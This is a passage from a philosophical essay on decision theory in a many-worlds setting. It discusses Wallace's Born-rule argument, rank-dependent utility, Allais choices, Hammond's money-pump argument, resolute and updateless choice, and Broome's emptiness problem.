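In his chapter, Wallace presents Price with a dilemma. If the agent expresses its concern by giving bad outcomes a much lower utility, it still maximizes expected utility. If it instead refuses to accept a terrible outcome at any positive weight, it violates continuity, because it would have to distinguish a weight of zero from every tiny positive weight. Wallace reasonably doubts that any physical agent could do this.

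But the dilemma leaves out the rank-dependent rule. With r(p) = p², a terrible outcome on a branch of very small weight lowers the total only slightly, so the rule satisfies continuity. Yet no choice of utilities turns the rule into a weighted sum, as the Allais choices showed. To exclude it, Wallace must appeal to diachronic consistency again, and an agent who cares about fairness among successors will deny that their preferences should be local.

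Wallace has a better answer to Price's doubt that weight should matter at all. Suppose that one act gives a prize on branches of total weight 0.3 and another gives it on branches of total weight 0.4. The equivalence lemma lets us assume that the second act gives the prize on the same branches as the first, plus an additional branch of weight 0.1. The acts then differ only for the successor on the additional branch, who is better off with the prize. If helping one successor without harming the others is always an improvement, the second act is better. An Outcome Egalitarian would have to say that this real person's gain doesn't matter, because the prize already exists under both acts.

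This argument relies on only a weak part of diachronic consistency, which the rank-dependent rule also satisfies. It shows that more weight for a good outcome is better, but not that value is proportional to weight. Price would resist even the weak part in some cases. He thinks many people would prefer that a parent leave $1,000 to each of seven children rather than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. But that preference implies a much stronger dislike of inequality than the rank-dependent rule does, and it is harder to defend because nobody benefits from the equality.

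### The variety rule

Wallace gives a similar answer to the case of the student who wants to study physics on some branches and history on others. In the version he discusses, which the philosopher Adam Elga suggested in a seminar, the student prefers physics. Wallace asks why the successor who is assigned history doesn't switch to physics, since switching would not harm their counterpart. If the successor would switch, the student violates diachronic consistency. If the successor would not switch, Wallace's view is that the student simply assigns a high utility to studying history as the result of a quantum process, and can still maximize expected utility.

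The redescription misstates this student's reason. They stay in history because a counterpart is studying physics, not because they value the process that made the choice. If they learned that the counterpart had given up physics for history, they would have a reason to switch, even though the process on their own branch would be the same. As with Ann's fair draw, the redescribed outcome tacitly includes a fact about something else.

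Mandolesi points out that the definition of a reward can also rule out any value in variety from the start. If the student finds physics and history equally good, and we therefore count them as the same reward, branching indifference implies that the student gains nothing by studying both on different branches. If we instead treat them as separate rewards, diachronic consistency gives the same result, but only if each successor ignores what the other is studying.

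### Albert's objections

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately absurd alternative to the Born rule, under which an agent cares about each branch in proportion to the branch's weight multiplied by the agent's body mass there. A heavier successor matters more because "there is more of him". Suppose that two branches have equal weight and the agent wins a prize of utility 1 on one of them. If the agent's mass is 70 kg on both branches, the value is 0.5. If the winner's mass increases to 105 kg, the value rises to 105/175 = 0.6. Albert uses the rule to ask what makes squared amplitude a better measure of concern than anything else that differs between branches.

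Wallace replies that the rule violates diachronic consistency. None of the successors cares how fat they are, but the original agent wants the winners to get fatter and the losers to get thinner, so the agent would have a motive to hire minders to control their diets. In this case the conflict seems to be a real defect, because nothing about body mass would give the successors a reason to cooperate.

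But a more serious view has the same structure as the fatness rule. If we replace the agent's mass on each branch with the number of people there, and the prize with their average welfare, the rule gives the overall average welfare across branches. A successor who considered only their own branch would be indifferent to adding people at its existing average, but the original agent would want to add them if that branch was better than the others. Wallace's axiom therefore excludes one form of average utilitarianism for the same reason that it excludes the fatness rule. An average utilitarian can give the successors a reason to cooperate, since they may all want to raise the average across branches. Calling that aim a failure to plan does not refute it, whatever we think of the aim itself.

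Albert's broader objection is that the programme answers the wrong question. He argues that even if Wallace has shown how someone who believes in many worlds should bet, this does not explain why we observe the frequencies we do, or why those frequencies should lead us to believe the theory. Wallace accepts that his proof does not settle how evidence supports quantum mechanics, and refers readers to work by others, including Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold.

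In *Everett and Evidence* (2010), Greaves and Myrvold consider an agent who is unsure which theory of an experiment is correct. They adapt Savage's axioms to apply whether the experiment has one outcome or many, and show that the agent should learn about branch weights from observed frequencies in the same way that it would learn about chances. They do not try to derive the Born rule. Their result may answer Albert's question about evidence, but it gives no independent support for adding across branches, because any axioms that lead to expected utility must already imply separability.

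### Kent, and weights without decision theory

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, doubts that a successful account of evidence would settle how to act, or vice versa. He describes toy multiverses whose branches have weights that play no part in either rational choice or theory testing, and argues that these two roles are logically separate.

Kent also thinks Wallace's method is incoherent because it applies a mathematically precise decision theory to branches that have no precise boundaries. Wallace admits that his model is artificially precise, and says that a rational strategy should not exploit artefacts of the model. This reply seems adequate for branch number, because a finer description can greatly increase the number of branches with a prize while leaving their total weight almost unchanged. An agent can therefore use the weight without relying on an arbitrary description.

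Kent also claims that coherent and rational strategies can violate Wallace's axioms even in theories that define branches and their weights precisely. Branch counting is a plausible example. If the laws of nature fixed the number of branches, Wallace's physical argument for branching indifference would no longer apply. An agent could then add up the value of all its branches, counting each once, and its successors would agree with its plans. Its preferences would still be additive, but they would not use quantum weights.

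Another worry is that the decision-theoretic proof assumes what it sets out to prove. To describe agents on separate branches, an Everettian has to disregard some very small parts of the quantum state. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that we can't dismiss low-weight branches as improbable before showing that weights are probabilities. *Incoherent?* (2025) concedes that the proof would be circular if decision theory gave the only reason to disregard these parts, but denies that it is the only reason.

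Other recent work avoids decision theory. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives squared amplitudes by requiring that weights remain stable when we describe the outcomes more finely, without assumptions about preferences. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) defends adopting the Born rule as an explicit postulate. An inequality-averse agent could accept either proposal, since the rank-dependent rule uses the same weights.

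## Choices made in stages and the threat of exploitation

An agent may dislike inequality across branches while its successors consider only what is still possible for them. The successors may then undo the agent's plan, and a trader who foresees this can profit. This is the strongest practical argument for independence, and it applies to anyone who decides in stages, whether or not there are many worlds.

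### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond gave the argument its standard form in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He described a decision as a tree, in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance events. The branches of such a tree may be mere possibilities or branches of a quantum state. As later writers usually present it, the argument has two conditions:

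1. Dynamic consistency: at each later point, the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.
2. Ignoring closed-off branches: at each point, the agent's choice depends only on what is still possible.

The literature calls the second condition consequentialism or separability. (Hammond's own labels differ. He used "consistency" for something close to the second condition, and "consequentialism" for the requirement that the shape of the tree should not affect which consequences the agent ends up with.)

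Together, the conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and will get to choose between them with probability p and otherwise get C. If it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so an agent that ignores closed-off branches picks A. By dynamic consistency, picking A must also be the plan it judged best at the start. It therefore prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are. In Hammond's full theorem, his conditions also guarantee that the agent has a consistent ranking of lotteries, and adding continuity makes it an expected-utility maximizer.

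The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, that Hammond's principle relies on four separate conditions, including dynamic consistency and separability. We can therefore ask what happens to an agent that keeps one of these two and rejects the other.

### The Allais choice in stages

We can turn the first of Allais's choices into a two-step decision. With probability 0.89, the agent gets $1 million and has nothing to decide. Otherwise, it chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, an agent that plans to gamble faces the same chances as in Allais's original gamble. The table shows how the rank-dependent agent compares the options, again with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million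 and $5 million.

| When the agent compares | Value of taking the million | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, over everything that may happen | 1 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| At the later point, over what is still possible | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 |

At the start, the agent plans to take the million. If it later reaches the choice and ignores the closed-off branches, it gambles instead. It switches because the extra gain from $5 million reaches only a tenth of the original weight, which the agent counts as a hundredth, but 10/11 of the weight left at the later point, which it counts as about 0.83.

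Some people who make the usual Allais choices would keep to their plan here. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes an agent, Frieda, who would take the certain million at the later point. She abandons her plan when the 0.89 chance leads to nothing instead of $1 million. In that case, she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million at the start, but takes the million if she gets to choose later.

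### Paying for what was free

A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) adds that the agent must know in advance which offers it will face, because losing money to someone better informed need not indicate irrationality.

The simplest pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the rank-dependent agent owns a ticket for Allais's gamble, and a trader offers to replace it with a certain million for $1,000. If utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, the trade raises the value of the agent's holdings from 0.9901 to 0.999, so it accepts. If the 0.89 event then doesn't occur, the trader offers to swap the million for the rest of the original gamble, for another $1,000. The agent accepts again, because it values the rest of the gamble at 1.65 and the million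 at only 1. It now has the gamble it started with and is $2,000 poorer. If the 0.89 event does occur, the agent gets the million that its ticket would have paid anyway, minus $1,000.

An agent that foresees the second offer can refuse the first. But in another pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond and others, the agent loses because of its foresight. It starts with a certain million, and the trader asks for $1,000 to go away. If the agent refuses and the 0.89 event fails to occur, the trader will offer the gamble in exchange for the million. The agent knows that it would accept. Refusing to pay is therefore worth 0.9901, while paying is worth 0.999, so the agent pays, and it would have paid anything up to $9,900. It ends up with $999,000 whatever happens, although it could have kept the full million by turning down both offers.

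Frieda would escape this pump, because she would turn down the gamble. Gustafsson describes another that works on anyone who makes the usual Allais choices. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets an 11% chance of $1 million (heads) or Allais's gamble (tails). After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange the 11% chance for a 10% chance of $5 million, or Allais's gamble for a certain $1 million, for a fee of $2,000 either way. If the fee is small enough, the agent will accept whichever offer it gets. But before the toss, it can work out that making both exchanges would leave its overall chances unchanged, at 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. It will therefore pay $1,000 at the start to avoid the offers, though it could have refused them for free.

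### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling choices like these. A naive agent picks the best plan without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent (McClennen's term) picks the best plan and carries it out. When the trader asks for $1,000 to go away, a rank-dependent agent of each type responds as follows.

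| Type of agent | Pays at the start? | If the 0.89 event fails to occur | Value of the result, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Swaps the million for the gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has no offer to consider | 0.999 |
| Resolute | No | Keeps the million | 1 |

Only the resolute agent does as well as it could. It is dynamically consistent, but it does not ignore closed-off branches, so Hammond's theorem does not apply to it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post, uses this exception to support its main thesis that satisfying independence is enough to avoid exploitation but not necessary. The post compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually found they could drop without contradiction.

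The post originally offered sophisticated choice as a second way of escaping money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that a sophisticated agent never goes back on its plan but may still pay for something it could have kept for free, which is what being money-pumped usually means. The author agreed and added a note that such an agent is exploitable. The thesis therefore depends on whether resolute choice is rational.

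An updateless agent acts like the resolute one here. It values keeping the million at 1 and accepting the gamble at 0.9901, and does not repeat the comparison when the 0.89 event fails to occur. But *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a sequel to the 2026 post, explains that a resolute agent updates its beliefs and follows a plan chosen earlier, whereas an updateless agent chooses its policy from its standpoint before any observation. If Omega asks for $100 and the agent has never thought about such a case, a resolute agent has no plan to follow. An updateless agent can still work out which policy would have been best before the toss, and pay.

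The counterfactual mugging also shows that an agent that satisfies independence can lose money by ignoring closed-off branches. Suppose an agent maximizes expected money and updates on what it sees. Before Omega tosses the coin, the agent knows that it would refuse to pay on heads, so it should be willing to buy a contract that forces it to pay. However the coin lands, it will then be poorer than an updateless agent by the price of the contract. Hammond's trees leave out cases like this, because the chances in them do not depend on what the agent would do elsewhere in the tree. But the sophisticated agent suffers the same kind of loss, and this agent's preferences are additive. So the fault may lie in ignoring closed-off branches rather than in violating independence.

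### What arguments for utility assume

Scott Garrabrant went further in a December 2022 comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. He called expected utility maximization a mistake because every argument he knew for it assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

This describes Hammond's argument well. It even fits Benja Fallenstein's defence of expected utility in a 2012 LessWrong post. Fallenstein imagined a genie, a perfectly rational AI that chooses among complete plans covering every situation, and so has no need to drop any worlds from consideration. But Fallenstein still defended independence by appealing to what you would think after updating. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive to you, and the other result would make it no less attractive, you should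 already find it more attractive.

Garrabrant's observation weakens these arguments but does not show that their conclusion is false. An agent can keep caring about worlds it has excluded and still add up their values, as the updateless agent that pays Omega does. Such an agent would violate independence only if what happens in the excluded worlds changed how much it valued what happens in this one.

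### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once we ask how it works. When the time comes to choose, the rank-dependent agent either prefers the gamble or does not.

If an agent prefers the gamble and keeps the million anyway, it acts against its own preference. This seems irrational if the preference already takes account of everything the agent cares about. The agent might say it is better off following its plan than it would have been without one. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan. By the later point, the alternative to following the plan is the gamble, which the agent prefers.

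If the agent no longer prefers the gamble, it has changed its preferences. This may protect its money, but Gustafsson aimed to show that the original preferences are irrational, and the agent's need to give them up to avoid exploitation seems to show that he is right.

He also considers an agent that cares about sticking to its plans, so keeping the million as planned is a better outcome for it than abandoning the plan for the gamble. He thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. Having once adopted a plan gives someone no reason to follow it after their reasons for adopting it have gone. Similarly, once an agent can no longer have something for free, the chance it missed is a sunk cost.

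*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* disputes the claim that acting against a preference between gambles must be irrational. In its example, the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats, and must choose between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Its goal does not determine which it should choose, so either choice seems rational. If an agent's ends concern only outcomes, its preference between two gambles is just one acceptable way of pursuing those ends, and it may act against that preference to avoid a certain loss. Hammond's argument then fails. It also fails if the agent's attitudes to gambles are among its ends, because a sophisticated agent that pays the trader gets something it wants for its money, and we cannot call the payment irrational.

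This defence works well for someone who is cautious only as a way of getting more of what they want. It works less well for an agent that objects to inequality across branches, because that agent cares about the pattern itself and so cannot treat its preference for one pattern over another as optional. The defence would excuse the agent for paying the trader, but the agent would presumably rather keep its money.

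### Whether the preference was always about the whole

Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma in a comment on the 2026 post, and the author replied that the dilemma misdescribes the agent, whose preference was always about the whole course of events. At the later point the agent still prefers the plan with the million, so it neither acts against its preference nor changes it. On this view, 1.65 is what the gamble would be worth if the agent cared only about what is still possible.

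The post's main example is ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which recommends maximizing the rate at which wealth grows over time. Suppose a bet raises your wealth by 50% if you win and cuts it by 40% if you lose, with equal chances. On average you gain 5% per bet. But one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what you had, so if you keep betting everything, your wealth will tend to shrink. The approach amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth for bets that multiply wealth, and expected wealth for bets that add or subtract fixed sums. According to the post, an agent whose measure of value changes with the kind of bet violates independence, yet nobody can exploit it because it follows a single strategy throughout.

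One commenter doubted that the agent violates independence. It may be maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and following different policies in different surroundings to serve that goal. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would then make the same choices. The author replied that the choices differ for bets of fixed sums. Suppose someone with $10,000 is offered an even chance of winning $6,000 or losing $5,000. An agent following ergodicity economics would accept, since the average gain is $500. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse, because the bet multiplies wealth by either 1.6 or 0.5, and the product of those factors is less than 1. The commenter answered that the two agents nearly agree when bets are small compared with wealth, and that when bets are large, the logarithmic agent seems better at making wealth grow because it avoids ruin.

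Another commenter pointed out that sticking to a plan does not show that an agent violates independence, since expected-utility maximizers stick to their plans too. The post would need a case where the agent keeps to its plan even though it would choose differently if it considered only what was still possible. This objection seems right. The example also has little to do with excluded worlds. A growth rate combines wins and losses that happen to the same person, one after another, whereas the rank-dependent agent has to care about a million that it did not receive.

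### When the closed-off branches exist

The reply that the preference was always about the whole is coherent without ergodicity economics, but it leaves open why an agent should still care about possibilities that have come to nothing. The economist Mark Machina, whom *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes, held that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. Gustafsson would treat it as a sunk cost. If only one world exists, Gustafsson's view seems stronger. At the start, the gamble looked bad because it could leave the agent with nothing when it would otherwise almost certainly have been rich. By the later point, the 0.89 chance of a million has gone, so nobody anywhere has that money.

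If all the branches exist, successors on 0.89 of the weight do have the money. If the remaining successors gamble, they create a few people with nothing in a multiverse where everyone else is rich. An agent that dislikes this kind of inequality therefore has the same reason to reject the gamble as it had at the start, and does not need any loyalty to its earlier plan.

Machina's own example, adapted from Diamond's, shows the difference. A mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it outright to either of her children, Abigail and Benjamin. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother doesn't want to toss again. Gustafsson explains this by redescribing the outcomes, as with Ann's fair draw. If the coin was quantum, we can also say that Benjamin has the treat on the other branch, so giving it to him here too would leave Abigail without one on either branch.

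The branches do not help every agent that violates independence. Someone who wanted the safe plan out of prudence, because they had only one life, gains nothing from the millions their counterparts have. Once the branches have split, this person has the same reason to reconsider as someone in a single world.

The kind of chance also matters. Suppose the trader uses digits of pi that the agent has not yet calculated, instead of a quantum measurement. When the agent learns the digits, it finds that the branches it has excluded never existed. If the reality of excluded branches was its only reason for keeping to its plans, it now has no reason to, and the trader can exploit it as before. An updateless agent that cares about worlds whether or not they exist avoids this, but it cannot answer Gustafsson by appealing to people who actually exist.

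Finally, an agent whose preference is about the whole must also count the branches that separated before the trader's first offer, and these may change its decision. Suppose the Allais problem takes place on branches with a total weight of 0.01, and the remaining weight is split equally between branches where people have nothing and branches where they have $5 million. Under the rank-dependent rule, planning to take the million is worth 0.505² + 0.495² = 0.50005, and planning to gamble is worth 0.5049² + 0.496² = 0.50094. The agent should therefore plan to gamble, and it will still want to when the time comes, so the trader's threat to offer it the gamble has no force. If everyone on the other branches had nothing, the agent would plan to take the million and would keep to that plan as long as it continued to count those branches.

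## Expected utility over whole multiverse states

An agent that wants variety or equality across branches cannot value the branches one at a time. It can still maximize expected utility if we treat the entire multiverse state, rather than each branch, as an outcome. The agent then assigns a number to every complete state, by any method, and averages these numbers only when it does not know which state is actual.

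A defender of expected utility can therefore reply that the theory is intact, because the independence axiom has only ever applied to mutually exclusive outcomes, and coexisting branches are not mutually exclusive. Whole multiverse states are, so the axiom can hold for any remaining uncertainty about which of them is the real one.

### The two levels of Dai's algorithm

The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* already works this way. The agent cares about a list of programs, and what each program does follows from its code. With unlimited reasoning power, the agent would know exactly which multiverse state each possible choice leads to. A real agent cannot follow every calculation to the end, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible results. In McAllister's version for whole policies, the value of a policy f is

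EU(f) = M(f, S1) × U(S1) + M(f, S2) × U(S2) + ...

Here S1, S2 and so on are multiverse states, and M(f, S1) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that S1 obtains if the agent follows f. U combines the histories of the worlds in a state into a single value, which does not have to be a sum over those worlds. The agent always adds these values across states, weighting each by its state's probability.

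The counterfactual mugging involves both levels. The heads world and the tails world are both on the agent's list, and U is the average of the two balances. The agent is uncertain only about Omega's prediction procedure, which is a piece of code. Suppose the agent thinks that if it pays, the procedure will predict this with probability 0.9. Paying then leads to ($0, $10,100) with probability 0.9 and to ($0, $100) with probability 0.1. These states have utilities of 5,050 and 50, so paying has an expected utility of 4,550. The weight of one half on each world is part of U, while 0.9 and 0.1 measure the agent's uncertainty. Because U is also a weighted sum here, we could multiply all these numbers together without noticing the difference. If U were the balance in the poorer world, the halves would drop out, but 0.9 and 0.1 would remain.

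Dai noted that averaging across states assumes expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and called it "a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved". He returned to the point in a March 2026 comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, to answer Garrabrant, who had found it odd to formalize updateless decision theory as expected utility maximization. Dai explained that his theory came partly from asking what happens without independence, and wrote that as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

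So the formalism shows that an agent can still maximize expected utility over whole states, but not that it must. The agent could apply the rank-dependent rule to mathematical uncertainty too.

Dai also included ordinary uncertainty about the laws of physics in U, because an agent that does not know which program describes its universe has preferences over all the candidates. An agent that cares only about what exists would treat this uncertainty as residual, so the line between the two levels depends on which worlds the agent cares about.

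### A quantum coin and an unknown digit

The difference between the levels matters when an agent that values diversity by the square-root formula chooses between two random devices. One gives the agent an apple or an orange depending on a quantum measurement with two equally weighted results. The other gives it an apple if some distant digit of pi is even and an orange if the digit is odd. The agent has not calculated the digit and considers even and odd equally likely, but the digit is the same on every branch.

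| Option | What happens across the branches | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Take an apple | Apples everywhere | √1 = 1 |
| Quantum coin | Apples on half of the weight, oranges on the other half | √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 |
| Unknown digit | Apples everywhere or oranges everywhere, with equal chances | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

An observer on a single branch would assign 50-50 odds to both devices, but the agent will give up as much as 29% of the value to use the quantum coin and nothing to use the digit.

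This agent also satisfies independence for one device and violates it for the other. Suppose it likes apples slightly better, so we multiply the term for oranges by 0.9. Apples everywhere are now worth 1 and oranges everywhere 0.9. The agent will get an apple on tails (or if the digit is odd), and it chooses which fruit it gets on heads (or if the digit is even).

| Fruit on heads, or if the digit is even | Value with the quantum coin | Value with the unknown digit |
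|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | √0.5 + 0.9 × √0.5 ≈ 1.34 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 |

Since the agent prefers apples everywhere to oranges everywhere, independence requires it to choose the apple. It chooses the apple with the digit but the orange with the quantum coin.

The rank-dependent agent behaves in a similar way. When branch weights settle Allais's gambles, it takes the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If two unknown digits of pi settle them instead, with all hundred combinations equally likely, everyone on every branch gets the same prize. Each state then contains no inequality and is worth the utility of its prize. The sure million has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 1.09, so the agent gambles in the first choice as well. Probably few people who make the usual Allais choices would change their minds on learning whether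 branch weights or digits of pi settle the gambles. If so, inequality between branches doesn't explain their caution.

An ordinary coin that has already landed, like the covered coin in the kidney case, is harder to classify. If the agent counts only the branches ahead of it, the coin is like the digit, because it shows the same face on all of them. But the coin may show the other face on branches that separated before the toss. If the agent counts those too, and its counterparts there face the same choice, the coin produces variety across branches just as a quantum coin would. Dai's opaque box depended on a toss that had already happened, so an Everettian who wanted both fruits eaten somewhere would have to decide which branches to count before paying the penny.

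The agent should also consider that the Everett interpretation may be false. If only one result occurs, the quantum coin produces a single kind of fruit and is worth 1. Suppose the agent cares only about what exists and gives the Everett interpretation a probability of one half. The quantum coin is then worth 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.21, and the agent will give up about 17% to use it.

### What the agent keeps and what it gives up

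The agent still has a numerical utility function. If its preferences among lotteries over states meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, their theorem gives each state a utility. These utilities contain more information than a ranking of known states. Squaring the diversity formula would change no choice between known states, but it would raise the value of the mixed state from 1.41 to 2 while leaving apples everywhere at 1. This matters if the agent can either have apples everywhere or bet on digits of pi, getting the mixed state if it wins and no fruit anywhere if it loses. It needs a 71% chance of winning to take the bet under the original formula, but 50% is enough under the squared one.

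If the agent has finitely many policies, at least one still has the highest expected utility. By carrying out that policy, the agent avoids the trader's money pumps, as a resolute agent does.

An agent whose preferences are not additive across worlds cannot evaluate each world separately, which makes the best policy harder to find. For example, an agent might make any of 20 observations, each in a different world, and choose between two actions after each. If its preferences are additive and each action affects only the world where it is taken, the agent can make 20 separate choices. Otherwise, it may have to compare all 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies.

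Choosing one action at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent that values diversity sees the result of a quantum measurement and then picks a fruit. In the first of McAllister's two versions, it considers only what to do after the result it has seen. If it has no idea which fruit it would pick after the other result, apples and oranges look equally good, and it may pick an apple. Its counterpart in the other branch may reason the same way and also pick an apple, leaving no variety. In the second version, the agent compares all four policies and chooses one that gives a different fruit after each result.

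The agent also gives up unique weights for worlds. If an additive agent uses the same utility function in every world, we can calculate the weights from its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to whole states, provides no such weights. The diversity formula contains branch weights only because we put them there. Independence at this level would also permit a U that didn't depend on squared amplitudes, or one that depended more on lighter branches. We can still measure how likely the agent considers an even digit by offering it bets that pay the same on every branch.

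Finally, an agent that wants variety across worlds cannot ignore the worlds that its observations exclude, because it has to know which fruit people are eating there before it can choose its own. Dai remarked that an agent can "safely ignore" a program that never gives it the current input and does not depend on its output. This is safe for additive preferences, since the value of such a world cancels when the agent compares its options.

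By contrast, once the agent learns that the digit is even, it can usually ignore the states where the digit is odd, which mathematics excludes. It adds across states, so their contribution cancels when it compares policies. The exception is when its policy affects what would have happened in those states, as in a mugging where Omega consults a digit of pi instead of tossing a coin.

### Putting everything that matters into the outcome

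Treating whole states as outcomes is one case of a more general defence of the independence axiom. When a reasonable preference seems to violate the axiom, defenders say that the outcomes were described incompletely. Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) builds this defence into its definition of an outcome, which is a record of everything about the world, past, present and future, that matters to the agent for its own sake, and of nothing else.

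Fallenstein applies the definition to a parent who has one old car and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the car to either child directly. The parent may have this preference, but only if "I tossed a coin and the younger child got the car" and "I gave the car to the younger child" are different outcomes. Fallenstein holds that the parent's goal cannot be for each child to have had a 50% chance, because that "isn't a property of the world". The parent's belief that both results were equally likely is a property of the world, but the parent would have the same belief if the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decided which of them had behaved better and the parent could not predict the answer. A parent who would toss the coin but not ask the teacher must therefore want something other than to have considered both results equally likely.

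If all the branches exist, Fallenstein's test has a different result, because whether each child gets the car on half of the branch weight is a property of the world. A quantum coin splits the car this way, whereas the teacher would probably name the same child on nearly every branch. So the rule that excludes a preference for fair chances as such allows a preference for dividing a good across branches.

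Fallenstein raises the problem that this definition may be too permissive to constrain anyone. In the example, a manager, Alice, gives Bob a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a project he would have loved, and chose not to. If Alice can treat a bonus with that history as a separate outcome, it is unclear what the theory could forbid her to do. Fallenstein answers that Alice can care about anything she likes, but there are many things she doesn't care about, such as the exact arrangement of the atoms in the sun. The axioms constrain her wherever the differences between options don't matter to her.

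Fallenstein adds that what she cares about must be a feature of the world that doesn't depend on who is choosing. Two AIs with the same preferences, one controlling the stock markets and the other the world's nuclear weapons, may still come into conflict if what each wants depends on whether it could itself blow up the Earth. Unlike a special concern for "my branch", a preference over whole multiverse states meets this condition, because an agent's successors on every branch can share it.

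The dispute came up again in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. Thornley defended the axiom against the usual Allais choices by treating disappointment as part of the outcome. The author replied that the same defence could be given for any violation. In a note added to the post, the author distinguishes an abstract version of the axiom from an applied one. In the abstract version, outcomes can include feelings, context and the method of randomization, so no behaviour could violate the axiom and it gives no guidance. The applied version, where outcomes are things like money, goods and lives saved, does rule out some behaviour, and people regularly violate it.

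Multiverse states do not clearly belong to either version. We can describe them entirely in tangible terms, such as the share of branch weight on which people eat each fruit, without mentioning feelings or what might have happened. Independence still constrains preferences over lotteries on states described this way. For example, an agent that values apples everywhere and oranges everywhere at 1 each must not pay a penny to let the unknown digit decide between them.

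The axiom now restricts much less than before, though. It hardly restricts how someone bets on dice and roulette wheels, to the extent that their results divide across branches, because U can rank the possible divisions in any order. It does restrict bets on mathematics and on other facts that are the same on every branch. An economist watching someone bet at a casino would probably never see them violate the axiom.

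### Broome's requirement

Someone who wants to pay for the digit could still claim that "apples everywhere, after consulting pi" is a better outcome than "apples everywhere". To prevent this, we need a rule about which differences can make two outcomes distinct.

The philosopher John Broome discussed the same difficulty for transitivity. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, but if staying home when he could have gone to Rome differs from staying home when he could have gone mountaineering, Maurice has four alternatives and can rank them consistently. If such distinctions were allowed freely, transitivity would no longer rule anything out, which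 Broome called the "emptiness problem".

Broome's solution in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is to distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. He concludes that coherence alone cannot make preferences rational, because we need a view about which preferences are reasonable before we can test whether they are coherent. Mamou disagrees, arguing that decision theory does not determine which description of the alternatives is legitimate.

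If we accept Broome's requirement, we can ask whether the existence of other branches gives an agent a reason to care about a difference between outcomes. If the other branch exists, the outcomes "an apple here and an orange elsewhere" and "an apple here and an apple elsewhere" differ in what someone really eats, so the agent has a fact to care about. But that fact alone does not give the agent a reason to care, and it is unclear why an apple should be better because a stranger is eating an orange.

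Describing a branch's outcome partly by what happens elsewhere also causes a technical problem. If "an apple here and an orange elsewhere" is a possible outcome for each branch, we can write down a multiverse state that has this outcome on every branch. That state is impossible, because every branch has an apple and so there is no orange elsewhere. Ann's fair draw had the same problem when its probability was 1.

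Treating whole states as the outcomes avoids both difficulties. The states (apple, orange) and (apple, apple) are both possible, and they differ in what the person in the second world eats, which anyone may reasonably care about. They therefore pass Broome's test whether or not variety matters. An additive agent and an agent that values diversity can agree that these are different outcomes and disagree only about how much each is worth. Broome's test cannot settle that disagreement because it only concerns which outcomes to distinguish.

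The requirement is more useful for the unknown digit of pi. If the digit is even, people eat apples on every branch, just as they would if the agent had simply chosen apples. Coexistence therefore provides no reason to distinguish the two outcomes, and an agent that wants variety across branches has no reason to pay to consult pi. Someone who agrees with Diamond that a fair procedure matters in itself could still claim a reason to do so when the prize is a scholarship or a kidney.

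### Exclusivity among multiverse states

Exactly one multiverse state obtains, so the argument from exclusivity applies again at this level. If an unknown digit determines which of two states obtains, the other exists on no branch and so cannot affect the value of the state that obtains.

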